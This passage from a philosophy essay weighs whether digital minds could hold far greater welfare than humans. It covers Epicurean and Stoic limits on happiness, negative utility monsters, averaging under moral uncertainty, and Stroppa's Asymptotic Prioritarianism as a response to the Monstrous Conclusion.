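Epicurus set a limit on pleasure, but not on how bad pain can be. His assurance that intense pain is brief was meant for people with human bodies. A digital mind might have no body that fails under severe pain, so it could perhaps remain in such pain for years. Shulman and Bostrom think that both misery and bliss might exceed anything humans can experience.

Suppose that happiness still has a maximum of 1, but that one digital mind is in such agony that its welfare is −1,000. Ending its pain would take 900 of the 1,000 units, leaving enough for ten humans to reach the limit. Those 900 units would raise the digital mind's welfare by 1,000, but would raise the welfare of 90 humans by only 1 each. The mind would gain far more than the humans, yet end up no happier than they are. A limit on happiness therefore allows enormous benefits, but only for beings that start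 in enormous suffering. Such a mind might count as having 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity, since Caviola and Saad define welfare capacity elsewhere in their survey as a capacity for benefit or harm.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell uses a monster of this kind to defend utilitarianism. Nozick's example seems damning because people imagine the monster getting ever happier at everyone else's expense. If the monster starts out in massive suffering, it seems right to relieve it, even if others bear smaller harms. In a blog post about the paper, *Num Nums* (2021), Chappell suggests that the two cases feel different because benefits matter more the worse off their recipient is, a view called prioritarianism.

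His example weakens Nozick's objection, but it doesn't show that people ought to feed the happy monster. It suggests that happiness and suffering need separate treatment, and a person could accept an upper limit on happiness and still give great weight to extreme suffering. As part of their compromise, Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue for measures against the highly efficient production of suffering, even if humans have to give something up.

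The Stoics are the exception. They held that misery has no degrees, so a digital mind in agony would be no more miserable than any other being that is not wise. Few people would want to avoid the problem this way.

### A small chance of a very large happiness

People persuaded by the arguments for an upper limit may still not be certain. Suppose someone is 90% confident that no being can be happier than 1, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a digital mind could reach 1,000. The average of the two possibilities is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9. She would then treat the digital mind's happiness as worth about a hundred times a human's, although she thinks it is probably worth no more. To bring the average below 2, she would have to put the chance of the larger figure at about one in a thousand or less. No argument about the limits of pleasure seems strong enough to justify that much confidence.

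This result depends on averaging. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) explains that the usual method for averaging across ethical theories assumes that they all measure on the same numerical scale and that their measurements are comparable. That assumption is doubtful here. The Stoics did not assign amounts to happiness, so there is no Stoic number to average. Epicurus spoke of amounts, but it is not obvious that his maximum and a unit of Bentham's pleasure are the same size.

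The same beliefs can lead to opposite choices depending on the unit, as an example from the website Reducing Suffering shows. Someone can help either two elephants or one human. She thinks it equally likely that all animals count the same and that they count by brain size. On the second view, using the example's figures, each elephant counts for a quarter of a human. If she takes the human as her unit, the two elephants are worth 2 or ½, which averages 1.25, so she should help them. If she takes the two elephants together as her unit, the human is worth ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so she should help the human.

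The figure of 100.9 comes from taking a human's happiness as the unit. If the digital mind's happiness is the unit instead, the human's happiness is worth 1 if the limit holds and 0.001 if it does not. With the same 10% chance that the limit does not hold, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001, so the digital mind's happiness is worth only about 1.1 times the human's.

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that people should use human welfare as the unit, for artificial systems as well as animals, because they understand the value of welfare from their own experience. This would support the figure of 100.9. The argument is good when the uncertainty is about another creature's mind, but here some of the uncertainty is about human happiness itself. A person who doubts Epicurus does not know whether a calm and painless day is the best there could be or only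 a small fraction as good. Still, she knows what the day was like, which is more than she knows about the digital mind, so the larger figure is hard to dismiss.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes other methods, including one that uses the median judgement instead of the average. With 90% confidence in the limit, the median for the digital mind is 1, and the small chance of 1,000 makes no difference. But the same method would ignore a 10% chance that a digital mind was in extreme agony, which most people would think worth acting on.

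### Limiting the value of welfare instead

Stroppa considers whether an upper limit on welfare would avoid what he calls the Monstrous Conclusion, that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this conclusion, since one monster could have more welfare than everyone else put together, and so does anyone who ranks them by average welfare. A limit would block the conclusion in many cases, but Stroppa does not find the arguments for one convincing. He also thinks that a theory of population should cover every logically possible case, including those in which welfare has no limit.

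He proposes a limit on how much one individual's welfare can add to the value of a population. On this view, which he calls Asymptotic Prioritarianism, more welfare always makes a population better, but each further gain to the same individual adds less value, and that individual's total contribution stays below a ceiling.

One formula that behaves this way divides a person's welfare by that welfare plus 1. A human with a welfare of 1 then contributes ½, and a monster with a welfare of 1,000 contributes 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. No monster can contribute more than 1, so three humans with a welfare of 1, who contribute 1.5 between them, are better than any monster.

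The drawback is what Stroppa calls the Absolute Priority Condition. By the same formula, raising a human from 1 to 2 adds about 0.17. A monster whose welfare is already 9 contributes 0.9, so it can add less than 0.1 more. No improvement to the monster's life, however large, could matter as much as that modest gain to the human. Stroppa admits that this is counterintuitive. He replies that prioritarians who are serious about favouring the worse off must already accept something similar, namely that for a benefit of any size, there is someone so well off that giving it to them matters less than giving a small benefit to a worse-off person. He also argues that any theory that avoids the Monstrous Conclusion has to accept some version of the Absolute Priority Condition.

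His view also handles uncertainty better than an upper limit on happiness does. If there is a 10% chance that a digital mind's welfare is 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is 1, its expected contribution under the formula is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.999, or about 0.55. That is 1.1 times a human's contribution, compared with 100.9 times without the formula. Someone who adopts the view doesn't need to decide whether Epicurus was right about pleasure, but does need to be confident in the view itself.

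Copying remains a problem. By the formula, 1,000 digital minds with a welfare of 1 contribute 500 and 100 humans contribute 50, the same ratio as before. Stroppa acknowledges that adding up contributions also worsens another problem, because enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any population of excellent ones. He suggests combining his view with others that count a life as improving the world only if it is good enough, but large numbers of happy minds would still meet that standard.

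Epicurus and the Stoics would say that the monster is no happier than a wise human being. Stroppa can say that it is enormously happier, and that its extra happiness is good for it but does little to make the world better. A person could therefore agree with Aristotle that a god is far happier than any human being, and still deny that a world containing only a god would be better than a world full of happy people.
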